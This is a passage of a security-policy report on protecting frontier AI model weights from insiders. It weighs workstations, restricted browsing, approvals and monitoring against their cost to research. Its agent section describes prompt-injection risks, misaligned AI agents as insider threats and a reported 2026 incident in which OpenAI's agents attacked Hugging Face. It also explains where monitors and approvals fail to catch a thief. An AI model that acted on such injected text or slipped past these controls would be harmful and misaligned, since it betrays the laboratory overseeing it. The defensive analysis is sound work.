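| PyTorch, 2022 (compromised) | Anyone who installed the affected builds | Login keys and small files | An internal store of checked packages | Only for installations on the workstation itself |
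| Microsoft, 2020–23 (careless) | AI researchers could publish links to storage | 38 terabytes exposed, including workstation backups | Separate storage for public files | No |

No single control would have stopped more than three of the eight cases. A locked-down workstation would probably have prevented LastPass's loss, but it would have stopped Ding and Li only if the files they took couldn't be opened on any other machine. Even the most useful controls closed only a particular route, such as a home computer, a personal cloud account or a public link, and most of those routes had little to do with how much the person was trusted.

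### Do workstations stop a dishonest researcher?

Security specialists often infer that dedicated workstations protect honest researchers from attackers who might take over their machines but do little against a dishonest researcher, who already has access to the workstation.

The cases only partly support this. Of the two with compromised insiders, LastPass supports it strongly, but PyTorch supports it poorly because the malicious code could run on a server that the workstation merely connects to. Securing the workstation doesn't protect such servers, where much of the risk in machine-learning work lies.

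Privileged access workstations are also more useful against dishonest insiders than the inference suggests. Keeping attackers out doesn't help when the thief is the workstation's owner, but the workstation also limits where anyone using it can send data. Ding uploaded files from a work laptop to a personal account, and Li allegedly moved files the same way or onto a storage device. A machine that opens only approved sites and blocks unapproved storage devices would have stopped both transfers, as long as the files weren't also available on an ordinary laptop.

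That condition is hard to meet for documents. Ding's material came from Google's internal network, which many employees used every day. To keep it on locked-down machines, Google would have had to give much of its engineering staff a second computer or move the most sensitive documents somewhere with far fewer readers. A determined person could also have written down the important parts by hand. A limit on total outgoing data wouldn't have caught him either. If each of his 4,374 screenshots took up about a megabyte, they totaled a little over 4 gigabytes across roughly a year, an average well under the limit of 1 gigabyte a month that RAND suggested.

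The same limit would stop a checkpoint almost immediately. Researchers can use the weights without having them on their laptops, so the natural place for the limit is the cluster boundary, where it covers every transfer whichever computer the researcher uses. For a laboratory worried mainly about dishonest researchers taking weights, a strict limit there would provide most of the protection that the workstation's restrictions could. The workstation's distinctive benefit is protection against a hijacked laptop.

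None of the dishonest insiders in these cases needed an administrator's powers. Ding could read the documents because of his job, Li allegedly took files from his own work laptop, and the people who leaked LLaMA and Mistral's model had received the files from someone entitled to send them. This supports the main argument for stricter controls on researchers, that being able to read something valuable and having a way to move it out can be enough to steal or leak it. But nobody in these cases defeated a serious limit on outgoing data, so they don't show whether a researcher could.

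### What eight cases can't show

None of the eight incidents is a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights by one of the developer's own researchers. The eight are well-known cases rather than a complete survey, so such a theft may have happened, and may even be public.

These cases were also unusually easy to discover. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because somebody posted the files publicly. Google looked into Ding again because of a tip, after he had advertised his experience with its systems on stage in Beijing. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern after rumours spread. An intelligence service that obtained a checkpoint through a researcher, knowingly or not, would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might never find out. The sample therefore probably overrepresents impulsive or boastful insiders relative to capable attackers. If so,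 it makes blocking personal accounts look more useful than it would be against a state, and it may understate the value of controls that protect researchers' machines from professional intruders.

Failed attempts are missing too. If a workstation stopped an attacker, the company may not have noticed, and had little reason to announce it if it did. There is also no reliable count of people who had similar access and never misused it, so nobody can turn the eight incidents into a yearly rate or use them to test Nevo's illustrative 98 percent. The cases can show that a route exists and that a particular control would have closed it, but not how often people take it.

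A lab can learn more from its own records than from leaks at other companies. Google's logs contained evidence of Ding's uploads for 19 months before a tip led anyone to review all of it. Any developer with comparable logs could search them, without waiting for a tip, for transfers by everyone who has had raw checkpoint access, including people who have since left.

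## What would dedicated workstations, restricted browsing and monitoring do in research work?

Security teams developed administrator-grade controls for people whose sensitive work is occasional and predictable. A network administrator may change a firewall rule a few times a week, using the same few tools. A researcher with raw checkpoint access might load checkpoints 20 times a day, using code that someone outside the laboratory published last week. The controls would still provide some protection, but how much depends on which attacker the laboratory is worried about and how well each control fits the way researchers work.

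### Dedicated workstations

The reason for a separate computer is the clean source principle. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* says that everything a system's security depends on must be as trustworthy as the system itself, and that anything that can control the system counts as a dependency. A researcher's laptop controls a session on the cluster, the session starts jobs, and the jobs can read the checkpoint. Someone who controls the laptop can therefore read the checkpoint, however well the company protects the place where it is stored.

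A second sign-in factor, such as a hardware key, doesn't stop this attack. *Phase 2*, the workstation part of Microsoft's deployment guide, explains that an attacker on the computer can wait for the user to sign in and then steal the token, the small piece of data that other systems accept as proof of the sign-in. The attacker can also get past an approval step by acting as the user who already has approval.

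Many companies try to solve this with a jump box, an intermediate server through which every sensitive session has to pass. *Security Architecture Anti-patterns*, a paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls it a misconception that a jump box adds trust. It helps a company watch what administrators do, but malware on an administrator's laptop can still hijack the session. The NCSC treats any device that browses the web or reads external email as untrusted, and calls running a sensitive system from such a device "browse-up". Microsoft similarly tells customers that it "respectfully" disagrees with vendors who claim their security products make up for an insecure laptop. It bases this on incidents it has investigated, though it accepts that some customers will choose to take the risk. Microsoft sells the software its guidance recommends, but the NCSC gives the same advice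 and is a government agency with nothing to sell.

The NCSC recommends "browse-down" instead. People do sensitive work directly on a trusted device and keep risky activities, such as email and web browsing, in a separate environment that can't access that device. A laboratory could provide this environment with a second laptop, a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) or a thin terminal, which mainly displays sessions running elsewhere. The table applies the NCSC's reasoning to each option and to the reverse arrangement, which the NCSC advises against.

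| Arrangement | Where email and the web run | What an attacker gains by hijacking the browser | Where research strains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second laptop | On a different machine | The ordinary laptop and its accounts | Code, figures and error messages have to move between two machines |
| Secure laptop with a virtual machine for the web | Inside the virtual machine | The virtual machine, unless the attacker can break out of it | Shared copy and paste weakens the separation, so the company has to restrict it |
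| Thin terminal with separate remote sessions for research and the web | On a remote server | The remote web session | Nothing works without a good connection |
| Ordinary laptop with a virtual machine or remote desktop for research | On the laptop itself | The laptop, and with it whatever the research session can do | Very little, which is why people like it |

The last arrangement is popular, and even Microsoft comes close to recommending it. For organisations that can't afford physical workstations, Microsoft's *Deploy Cloud Privileged Access Workstations* suggests hosting them on a server and giving staff remote access. Staff who reach the hosted machine from the laptop they use for email are browsing up. The arrangement would still give a laboratory some protection. With file transfer switched off, an attacker on the laptop could see the screen and type commands, but couldn't download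 a terabyte checkpoint through the connection. The attacker would have to make the cluster send the checkpoint elsewhere, and the cluster's egress limit could stop that.

This points to a difference between researchers and administrators. RAND's SL2 already keeps weights on servers and off laptops, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, so a dedicated workstation mostly keeps attackers from using a researcher's access to send commands to the cluster. It does not stop malicious packages on the cluster, like the PyTorch one, which also count as dependencies of the checkpoint under Microsoft's definition.

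Researchers also need more tools than administrators do. According to *Configure Tactical Privileged Access Workstation*, guidance from the US cyber agency CISA, such a machine should run only what system administration requires, because each extra tool may introduce a vulnerability. Administrators' tools change slowly, while researchers use editors, notebooks, debuggers and plotting libraries that may change with every project. The practical answer is to run all of these on the cluster and keep only a terminal and an approved browser on the workstation. This suits someone who already works on the cluster all day much better than an engineer who debugs low-level software on a local machine.

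Dedicated workstations also complicate on-call work. GSMA's *Mobile Telecom Security Landscape Blog* (2025), from the mobile operators' trade body, describes more recent NCSC guidance that defines a privileged access workstation as a restricted and audited physical device. The GSMA concedes that this makes out-of-hours work less convenient than logging in from an ordinary computer. An on-call engineer would need to keep a dedicated laptop at home to deal with a training run that fails at 3 a.m.

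### Restricted browsing

The most detailed current rules for browsers and devices in AI research come from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Their report sets five levels of protection for research insights, on top of RAND's levels for weights, and puts most of these rules at the third, the counterpart of SL3. At that level:

- Researchers handle protected material in a browser kept apart from general browsing, through a separate profile, a virtual environment or a dedicated device.
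- That browser opens only approved outside sites.
- Personal devices can't connect to research systems, even through a company's private network.
- Researchers clone unknown outside code, which means downloading a full copy of a project, only in an environment separate from research files.
- Staff review outside packages one by one, and important projects use only fixed, vetted versions.
- Software on the computer limits screenshots, printing and copying text into unmanaged applications.

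These rules mainly protect against outsiders. A phishing page can't load in a browser that opens only approved sites, and malware that gets onto the machine some other way has trouble contacting the attacker. The rules also offer some protection against dishonest insiders, since a personal cloud account like the one Ding used wouldn't be on the approved list.

Researchers could still read papers in an ordinary browser, but moving material between that browser and the restricted environment would be harder. If a job failed with an obscure error message, for example, a researcher would usually paste the message into a search engine. A limit on copying text into unmanaged applications would block that, leaving the researcher to retype the message, ask for an exception or photograph the screen with a phone. Microsoft warns that overly strict security pushes people off the approved path, and photographing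 the screen would be an example.

An approved list also works best when each site has one trustworthy publisher, such as a supplier's administration page. It works badly for the public code hosts, package indexes and model libraries that researchers rely on, because anybody can upload to them. Approving one of these sites lets in strangers' code and may let a thief send files out. A laboratory can reduce both problems by copying what it needs to an internal store and blocking the sites, but somebody then has to decide what goes into the store.

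Cloning code in a separate environment protects against a risk that researchers often overlook. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that flaws in version-control software, which manages copies of code, could let a malicious project run commands at the moment of cloning, before the researcher runs the code. A separate environment contains that risk well, and the researcher can read the code there, run it and try it on a small public model. But if the method looks promising, the next step is to try it on the internal model, which means bringing over the code and the packages it depends on, which can number in the dozens. Reviewing each package is realistic for a product that changes slowly, but reviewers will be tempted to skim when the experiment may be dropped within a week.

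The three ways of separating a browser also vary widely in strength. A dedicated device keeps an attacker who compromises the ordinary browser away from research sessions. A separate profile is only a second set of settings in a browser on the same computer, so malware that escapes the browser can probably reach both profiles. It also appears to be browse-up under the NCSC's test, which requires that web browsing and sensitive work not share a processing environment. A laboratory that chose the weakest option would still meet the third level, but with much less protection.

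Only one of the 20 experts consulted at Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' workshop listed AI research as an area of expertise, while security engineers and security leaders were much better represented. That may be why the report specifies the security boundary in more detail than how everyday work should cross it. The report also cautions that its benchmarks are rough calibration tools and shouldn't be used as a compliance checklist, so a laboratory can adapt them.

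### Just-in-time access and two-person authorization

Microsoft runs Microsoft 365 on a principle it calls zero standing access, which means that none of its staff has privileged access to a customer's environment by default. This works because software does most of the operating and people seldom need to touch a server. When someone does, asking for permission adds little to an unusual task.

Just-in-time access protects mainly against stolen credentials. The UK's Cabinet Office tells its teams to limit a privileged session to 12 hours. If a researcher had permission for 12 hours on each of five working days, a stolen password would give no access for 108 of the week's 168 hours. The limit would hinder an attacker who had taken over the laptop much less, because they could use the researcher's permission during working hours. Two-person authorization is meant to stop someone acting alone,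 whether a dishonest employee or an intruder using an employee's account, and it works if the second person can tell a bad request from a good one.

Requiring a colleague to approve every checkpoint load is difficult when researchers load checkpoints often. In a team of ten people who each load a checkpoint 20 times a day, each person would have to approve about 20 requests a day and would soon do so by reflex. Even a careful approver would learn little, because a request to load a checkpoint for analysis looks the same whether the job only draws graphs or also copies the checkpoint somewhere it shouldn't, and the approver hasn't read the job's code.

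Long jobs cause a different problem. A training run can last for weeks, saving checkpoints through the night and reloading the latest one after a hardware failure. If the job depends on a person's 12-hour permission, it will fail the first time it restarts after the permission expires. The job therefore needs its own permission, such as a short-lived credential that the system renews automatically and that covers one checkpoint and one place to save results. This is safer than the usual arrangement, in which a job inherits all of its owner's permissions, and the researcher doesn't have to do anything after the job starts.

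Even the stricter proposals don't require approval for every checkpoint load. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply just-in-time access to the administration of research infrastructure at their third level, and require two people only at the fourth, for the most sensitive insights. RAND's scheme for weights requires several approvals at SL3 for a deliberate extra copy, which is rare if the approved tools work properly. A laboratory could sensibly do the same, letting jobs load checkpoints freely inside the cluster and requiring a second person only when someone wants a copy outside approved storage or a new route for data to leave the cluster.

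### Monitoring and false alarms

The simplest monitoring software applies fixed rules, such as an alert for any transfer above a certain size. Behavioural monitoring software learns what is normal for each account, including its working hours, the machines it uses and how much data it reads, and raises an alert when the account departs from that pattern. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest triggers such as spikes in data access, new routes into a protected area and odd administrative actions.

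Comparing an account's activity with its usual baseline is a good way to catch intruders who use an administrator's account. Such an account may never have read a customer's files, so one read stands out. Researchers routinely read enormous amounts of data. Comparing 30 checkpoints from one training run, at a terabyte each, means reading 30 terabytes, and the researcher may have read almost nothing the week before. A new project changes the pattern again. Software adjusted to allow all this will also allow a thief to read one more checkpoint. A dishonest researcher is even harder to catch, because their own past activity shaped the baseline.

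Suppose 300 people have raw checkpoint access, each works 250 days a year, and one of them steals a checkpoint on one of those days. Monitoring software flags 90 percent of days on which a theft happens and 1 percent of ordinary days. Over the year's 75,000 person-days, it raises about 750 false alarms, or three every working day. If it also catches the theft, about 750 of its 751 alerts are still false.

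A security team can investigate three alerts a day, but staying suspicious will be harder. After several hundred innocent explanations, the analyst will expect another one, and the thief will have one ready. Google's investigator had much stronger grounds for suspicion in Ding's case and still closed it. If the software judges each checkpoint load separately, at 20 loads per person per day, the same 1 percent rate produces 60 false alarms a day instead of three.

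Now suppose the software monitors only large transfers out of the cluster, which few researchers ever have a reason to make, and flags one ordinary day in 10,000. That gives seven or eight false alarms a year. If it also flags the theft, roughly one alert in eight or nine is real, and the team has time to investigate them all carefully. The improvement comes entirely from the choice of what to monitor. The software would still miss someone taking documents, and it would have to block transfers automatically to stop a theft over a fast connection.

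The case for monitoring the laptop's behaviour is stronger. Microsoft's *Phase 4*, the monitoring part of its deployment guide, covers how devices behave and which applications run on them, as well as privileged work. A researcher's reading habits vary from week to week, but a locked-down workstation should run the same few programs every day, so an unfamiliar program is worth investigating.

### One researcher's day under the full bundle

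Suppose a laboratory adopts every control at once. An interpretability researcher there is studying why an unreleased model sometimes claims to have checked a calculation when it hasn't. On her ordinary laptop, she reads email and a new paper with published code, and she opens an attachment in a convincing fake email. The attacker now controls the laptop, but it holds no research credentials and can't connect to the cluster, so the attacker can't use it to start stealing the model, as they could on an ordinary setup.

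She moves to the dedicated workstation and asks for access to the checkpoint. A colleague who knows the project approves it until that evening. Her first job, meant to record the model's activations on a few thousand arithmetic questions, fails with an error from a library she doesn't know well. She retypes the message into the browser on the ordinary laptop, finds the cause in a public forum and fixes it. The attacker has now seen the error message and may have learned which library the laboratory uses.

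The paper's method might help, so she clones the code in the separate environment and tries it on a small public model, where it works. To use it on the internal checkpoint, she needs two packages that aren't in the internal store, so she sends them for review. While she waits, she writes a simplified version of the method directly on the cluster. Nobody reviews it, because the laboratory reviews outside packages but not its own researchers' code.

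By mid-afternoon she suspects that the behaviour appeared at a particular point in training. To test this she needs to load 12 earlier checkpoints, but her permission covers only one. She sends a second request, and the same colleague approves it from a meeting without reading past the first line. The new jobs read 12 terabytes in an hour, and the monitoring software flags the spike. An analyst messages her and closes the alert after she explains.

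If she had been a thief, almost nothing that afternoon would have gone differently. Her colleague would have approved the same request, the analyst would have accepted the same explanation, and she could have added a few lines to her own code to write a copy somewhere. But if the laboratory had set its controls up properly, she couldn't have got the copy out, because the workstation opens only approved sites and the cluster caps outgoing data. The approvals and the behavioural alert interrupted her most often but would have done the least to stop her. The separate laptop provided its protection that morning without her noticing, and the cap on outgoing data would never have affected her research.

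### When an AI agent does the browsing

The researcher in that example does her own reading, installing and running, but she could now give much of this work to an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps with little supervision. If she asked an agent to reproduce the paper's method on the internal checkpoint, it would search the web, clone the code, install the packages and start the jobs from a server, under her account, while her restricted workstation only displayed the results.

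Rules about her laptop would no longer cover the risky part of the work. The approved list of sites applies to her browser, which the agent doesn't use. If the company has given the agent open internet access, it is browsing up from an environment that may be able to read the weights, which is worse than the arrangement the NCSC warns against. An approval rule is also weaker if the agent drafts a request and the researcher approves it, because only one person is involved. Comparing her activity with her usual baseline becomes much less useful once the agent starts 200 jobs overnight under her account.

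Agents also give attackers another route, because a web page or a code project's instructions can contain text written to make an agent run an attacker's commands. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list "prompt-triggered code execution" among the AI-specific ways to steal insights, and warn that internal assistants with broad access might reveal protected material to staff who aren't cleared for it. Their fourth level bans coding assistants that send data to outside vendors. An AI company's assistants usually run on its own models and servers, so the ban wouldn't cover the agents most likely to hold its researchers' credentials.

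An AI agent can do harm without an outside attacker. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that a model with authorised access can pose the same risk as a human insider if it pursues goals its operators didn't intend or makes mistakes. They write about the US government, where more than 1.3 million people had used the defence department's AI platform, and note that most official definitions of an insider refer to a person or to personnel. Programmes built on those definitions may therefore miss AI models. They acknowledge that much of the evidence for misbehaviour comes from controlled tests, which don't establish how models act in ordinary use. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, and restrictions on employees' laptops would have made no difference.

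Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call human and AI insiders "functionally indistinguishable". A company can give an agent new permissions for each task, record every command it runs and delete its working environment afterwards, and no employee would accept that. The paper's own recommendations are adversarial testing before use, continuous monitoring that can block an action, and controls that still work if both of those fail. These require more control over an agent than any employer has over its staff.

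The most useful first step is probably to give agents their own accounts instead of letting them use researchers' accounts. Microsoft already counts non-human accounts among privileged identities, so its scheme could treat an agent as a separate user, although an agent has no workstation to lock down. Each agent could hold a short-lived credential for one checkpoint and request a new one 200 times a night without fatigue. The logs would also distinguish the agent's actions from the researcher's.

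A laboratory could then rule that no agent may have open internet access and read access to a frontier checkpoint at the same time. Researchers can still reproduce a published method on an internal model by splitting the work between two agents. One, with internet access and a small public model, can collect the code and get it running. The other, with the checkpoint and no outbound connection, can apply that code to the internal model. Someone still has to check the code that passes between them, which may run to several thousand lines that neither she nor any colleague wrote.

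## How much research time would the controls cost?

No AI developer appears to have published a measurement of how much administrator-grade controls slow its researchers. Developers have described the slowdown only in words, or have given figures for related quantities such as computing power. Any estimate therefore has to rely on those partial figures, comparisons with other kinds of laboratory, and arithmetic.

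Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has come closest to measuring how much research time the controls would take. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security. It was running workloads there to measure the loss in productivity, but it gave no figure. In May it had written that it doubted isolated networks, which have no connection to the outside, would be feasible within one to two years.

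Even a published figure from Anthropic's prototype would be hard to apply to researchers' laptops. An isolated network is much more restrictive than a locked-down computer with a short list of approved sites, so the figure would probably overstate the research time lost to the administrator's bundle. It would also understate the time lost to extreme security as a whole, because the prototype did not focus on equally strong physical protection.

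Anthropic may already have better data. It says an earlier set of its protections includes more than 100 controls, among them software that lets only approved programs run and two-party authorization for access to weights. A company that has introduced such controls could compare how long its experiments took before and after.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said about the cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, reports that meeting stricter security standards in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and a significant number of other workloads were still on hold while engineers moved them to safer environments.

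OpenAI was describing limits on what models and jobs can reach, and it made the changes in a hurry. Its experience shows that isolating research jobs can take a lot of research time, but it is weak evidence about the effect of giving researchers a second laptop. After a public failure, the company also had a reason to stress how much it had given up.

The only percentage OpenAI gave was for monitoring its models, which took roughly 20 percent of the computing power used for the monitored inference (running models, as opposed to training them). This does not amount to a 20 percent slowdown in research, because only part of a laboratory's computing goes to monitored inference. If that part were 30 percent of its research computing, monitoring would use computing power equal to 6 percent of the total. Monitoring what researchers do on their computers would take far less, since a person produces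 much less activity than thousands of model runs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy starting in early April. Some researchers also left pretraining and reinforcement learning for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. If the 150 engineers spent three months on this and each cost the company $1 million a year, their time came to about $38 million. Anthropic didn't say how many researchers moved, so the amount of research time lost is unknown.

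This was mostly a one-time effort, and it produced some of the controls that interrupt researchers least. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Approvals, by contrast, are easy to introduce but take time every day.

### What the experts at RAND's workshop agreed on

The 2026 report on algorithmic insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is the best evidence of what specialists think about the cost. Twenty experts contributed, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten through written worksheets. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Of the 20, four had expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in human-intelligence attacks (which obtain secrets through people), three in hardware security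 and two in managing security products. The other four covered supply-chain attacks, radio attacks, AI safety and AI research.

Security measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration or organisational culture were highly controversial among experts. Experts on both sides generally didn't dispute that organisations needed strong security or that it would have large drawbacks. They disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks in a particular organisation.

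Security specialists have little reason to exaggerate how much their own measures get in the way, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the measures slow research, but poor evidence of how much. On the worksheets, the experts rated how feasible attacks were and how well defences worked, but weren't asked to estimate lost research time. Most were also judging the effect on other people's work.

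The experts probably disagreed partly because they had different attackers in mind. On physical security, some with traditional cybersecurity backgrounds questioned whether measures such as shielded and soundproofed rooms were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. A laboratory's staff might disagree less if they first agreed on which attacker they wanted to stop.

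Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect their first two levels of protection to impose a minimal burden. They expect the third, which contains most of their browser and device rules, to noticeably constrain how an organisation works, and they compare it to what security-conscious defence contractors already maintain. The fourth and fifth levels, with measures such as travel restrictions and isolated facilities, would probably reshape the organisation. But these are the costs of protecting ideas, and at the top two levels they expect protecting ideas to conflict more sharply with productivity than protecting weights. A laboratory that wanted to protect only its checkpoints should therefore face less disruption.

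### The shutdown at Los Alamos

Officials have rarely tried to estimate the cost of research time lost to safety and security concerns, but they tried to at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs and maintains American nuclear weapons. On 16 July 2004 its director suspended all work except activities the laboratory had designated as critical. In the preceding weeks, a laser had partially blinded a student who wasn't wearing eye protection, and staff had reported two classified computer disks missing.

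In *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the cost of the stand-down. The laboratory estimated it at $121 million, while the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratory, calculated an upper limit of $370 million. These figures equal about 6 percent and 18 percent of the laboratory's operating costs in fiscal 2004, which were about $2 billion.

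Most of the gap came from two decisions about what to count. GAO illustrated one of them with a hypothetical unit that has labour costs of $10,000 a day and spends 40 percent of its time on low-risk work and the rest on moderate- and high-risk work. Once the low-risk work resumed, the laboratory's method counted $6,000 a day as lost, while NNSA's method counted the full $10,000 until all the work had resumed. NNSA also included the cost of managers and other support staff who had returned to work but were supporting programmes that hadn't resumed.

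GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate, because the laboratory hadn't recorded how its staff spent their time. When NNSA later asked for corrected time records, the laboratory replied that producing them would take more than 16,000 hours and cost about $1.6 million. An AI laboratory that wants to know how much research time its controls take should therefore start recording how its staff spend their time before it introduces the controls.

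Time records wouldn't have shown the whole effect on research anyway. Scientists who couldn't run hazardous experiments wrote papers, planned future work and cleared a backlog of lower-risk projects, so the laboratory didn't lose all the hours it paid for. Programme managers told GAO that almost every programme had recovered by the end of fiscal 2005, and that the nuclear weapons programmes had changed only one major delivery date. But some programmes recovered by dropping less vital tests and leaving scientists less time to analyse results or fix a design. This raised the risk of later problems, which neither estimate included.

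Others paid too. Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, couldn't make 300 neutron generators because Los Alamos supplied one of the parts.

The comparison with AI researchers is weak because Los Alamos stopped work, including experiments with explosives and nuclear materials, while administrator-grade controls would let work continue at a slower pace. Almost all of the lab's low-risk activities, which included unclassified computer work, had resumed by mid-August, but some high-hazard activities didn't return to normal until the following May. The $121 million and $370 million figures reflect a shutdown rather than a slowdown, so they are a poor basis for estimating the cost of locked-down laptops.

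The shutdown is better evidence of how much research time an organisation may lose when its controls fail or its managers stop trusting them. Investigators found that the missing disks had never existed. Staff had assigned inventory numbers to disks that nobody created, and later falsified records to hide the mistake. The director was also responding to a wider pattern, since the laboratory had recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal 2002. Still, a laboratory that can't quickly establish where its secrets are may have to stop work to find out. An AI company that allows untracked copies of checkpoints could face the same problem after a suspected theft.

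Los Alamos also had continuing security costs. In later testimony to Congress, GAO reported that the laboratory had budgeted nearly $200 million for physical and cyber security in fiscal 2007, or about a tenth of its 2004 operating costs. That figure doesn't include the time scientists lost complying with security rules. Unlike frontier AI companies, Los Alamos also didn't have to compete with rivals to release a better product every few months.

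### How a two-minute delay adds up

AI researchers often work in short cycles in which they change some code, start a job, look at the result and decide what to try next. If a cycle normally takes *c* minutes and a control adds *d* minutes to each one, the control takes up *d* / (*c* + *d*) of the researcher's time. The same delay therefore takes up a larger share of a short cycle than of a long one.

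| Delay added to each cycle | 10-minute cycle | 24-minute cycle | 4-hour cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 2 minutes | 16.7% | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| 10 minutes | 50.0% | 29.4% | 4.0% |

A researcher whose experiments take 24 minutes each can complete 20 in an eight-hour day. If the controls added two minutes to each experiment, that number would fall to about 18. A colleague who starts two long jobs a day would lose only four minutes. A company-wide average could hide this difference, and those who lose the most time may be researchers debugging a training run while thousands of accelerators sit idle.

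These percentages assume that the researcher does nothing during the delay, but someone waiting for approval can often read a paper or work on another experiment. But delays are uneven. If 19 approvals out of 20 are instant and the other takes 40 minutes because the approver is in a meeting, the average is still two minutes, but the researcher may have lost track of the problem by the time the late one arrives.

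Researchers would also change how they work to avoid approval delays. Instead of trying 12 settings one at a time and stopping when one works, they might request one approval and run all 12 together. That saves time but uses more computing power, so measuring only hours would leave out part of the controls' effect.

Controls can also delay the AI agents that researchers use. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices it charges customers, and its 90th-percentile researcher more than $7,000. An agent can run experiments overnight, but if each one needs a person's approval, it will stop at the first request and wait until morning. A check that software can complete, such as issuing a short-lived credential for one checkpoint, would add only seconds. As agents do more of the work, the time lost to a control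 will depend less on how strict it is than on whether it needs a person to respond.

Slower research may also slow the improvement of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate, based on language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, that better algorithms roughly tripled effective computing power each year. Suppose this pace continued at a laboratory and depended entirely on its researchers' output. A 5 percent slowdown would reduce the laboratory's gain in a year from a factor of 3 to 2.84, and it would reach the threefold mark about 19 days late. After two years of the same slowdown, it would be about 38 days behind. The delay would be shorter if computing power limits progress more than researchers' time does.

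A laboratory could replace much of this guesswork with a trial. It could randomly assign half of the teams that volunteer to the locked-down machines for a month, then swap the groups and compare how many experiments teams completed with and without the controls. Quantitative trading firms would be a better comparison than Los Alamos because their researchers also run many short experiments on valuable code, but the firms have little reason to tell competitors how much their security slows them down.

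### What it costs to move alone

If every leading developer adopted the same controls and lost the same 19 days, their relative positions would stay roughly the same. A company that adopted them alone would lose the 19 days and possibly some customers, who could switch to a rival that released a better model first. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a competitive disadvantage if other market leaders don't follow.

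How much the lost time matters depends on how close the competition is. A company with a six-month lead could give up 19 days with little harm, but one that expects to release its model in the same week as a rival might lose a large contract. Security can also protect a lead, because a competitor that obtained the weights could catch up at once. A company that adopts the controls first may also win customers who care about security, such as banks and governments.

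The disadvantage gives companies a reason to want common rules even if each would reject the same controls on its own. In its August post, Anthropic similarly distinguishes pacing within a company, where it can choose safety over speed by itself, from pacing across the industry, which it says needs coordination between government and companies and should be verifiable. Controls on researchers would be harder to verify than a pause in training, since outsiders can't easily see whether staff follow rules about their laptops.

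### When would the controls pay for themselves?

The controls are worth their cost to the company in a given year if:

(cut in yearly theft probability) × (loss from a theft) > (share of staff covered) × (slowdown) × (yearly value of research)

Suppose the controls cover 30 percent of staff and slow them by 5 percent, at a company whose research is worth $10 billion a year. The yearly cost is 0.30 × 0.05 × $10 billion, or $150 million. If a theft would cost the company $20 billion, the controls have to cut the yearly probability of theft by more than 0.75 percentage points to be worth that cost. The four inputs are illustrative, and the table shows the results when one or two of them change.

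| Change to the inputs | Yearly cost of the controls | Cut in theft probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million | 0.75 points |
| Controls cover 5% of staff | $25 million | 0.125 points |
| Slowdown of 1% | $30 million | 0.15 points |
| Slowdown of 15% | $450 million | 2.25 points |
| Research worth $30 billion a year | $450 million | 2.25 points |
| A theft costs $5 billion | $150 million | 3 points |
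| A theft costs $100 billion | $150 million | 0.15 points |
| Controls cover 5% of staff, with a slowdown of 1% | $5 million | 0.025 points |
| Slowdown of 15%, and a theft costs $5 billion | $450 million | 9 points |

How much of the theft risk the controls must remove to achieve a 0.75-point reduction depends on the company's starting risk. If the yearly chance of theft is 10 percent, they need to remove less than a tenth of it. If the chance is 2 percent, they need to remove more than a third, and if it is below 0.75 percent, even perfect controls would not justify the research time they take. The known incidents are not enough to estimate this probability, so it is more useful to start from the reduction required. A security chief who can't estimate the risk may still be able to judge whether a set of controls would plausibly cut it by three points.

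The loss is almost as uncertain. A company whose model is stolen still has the model, so it loses only exclusive use. The $20 billion figure could be much too high if a foreign intelligence service ran the copy in secret, because the company might lose no customers. It could be too low if a rival used the copy to offer the same service at a lower price.

The share of staff may also understate the cost. People with raw checkpoint access probably include many of those doing the most valuable research, so 30 percent of the staff might produce half the value. The yearly cost would then be $250 million, and the cut needed would be 1.25 points. One-off spending matters less. The $38 million estimated earlier for Anthropic's redirected engineers would raise the cut needed by about 0.2 points, and only in the first year.

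A company should apply the test to each control separately, because an expensive control can look worthwhile when it is assessed together with an inexpensive one. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 4 percent. A strict egress limit on the cluster cuts it to 1.5 percent and takes almost none of the researchers' time. Adding approvals for every checkpoint load cuts it to 1 percent but slows the covered staff by 5 percent. Together the two controls cut the risk by 3 points for $150 million, which easily passes the test. But the approvals contribute only 0.5 points and account for nearly all of the cost, so on these numbers the company should keep the egress limit and drop the approvals. A dedicated workstation that slowed people by 1 percent would need to cut the risk by only another 0.15 points to pass.

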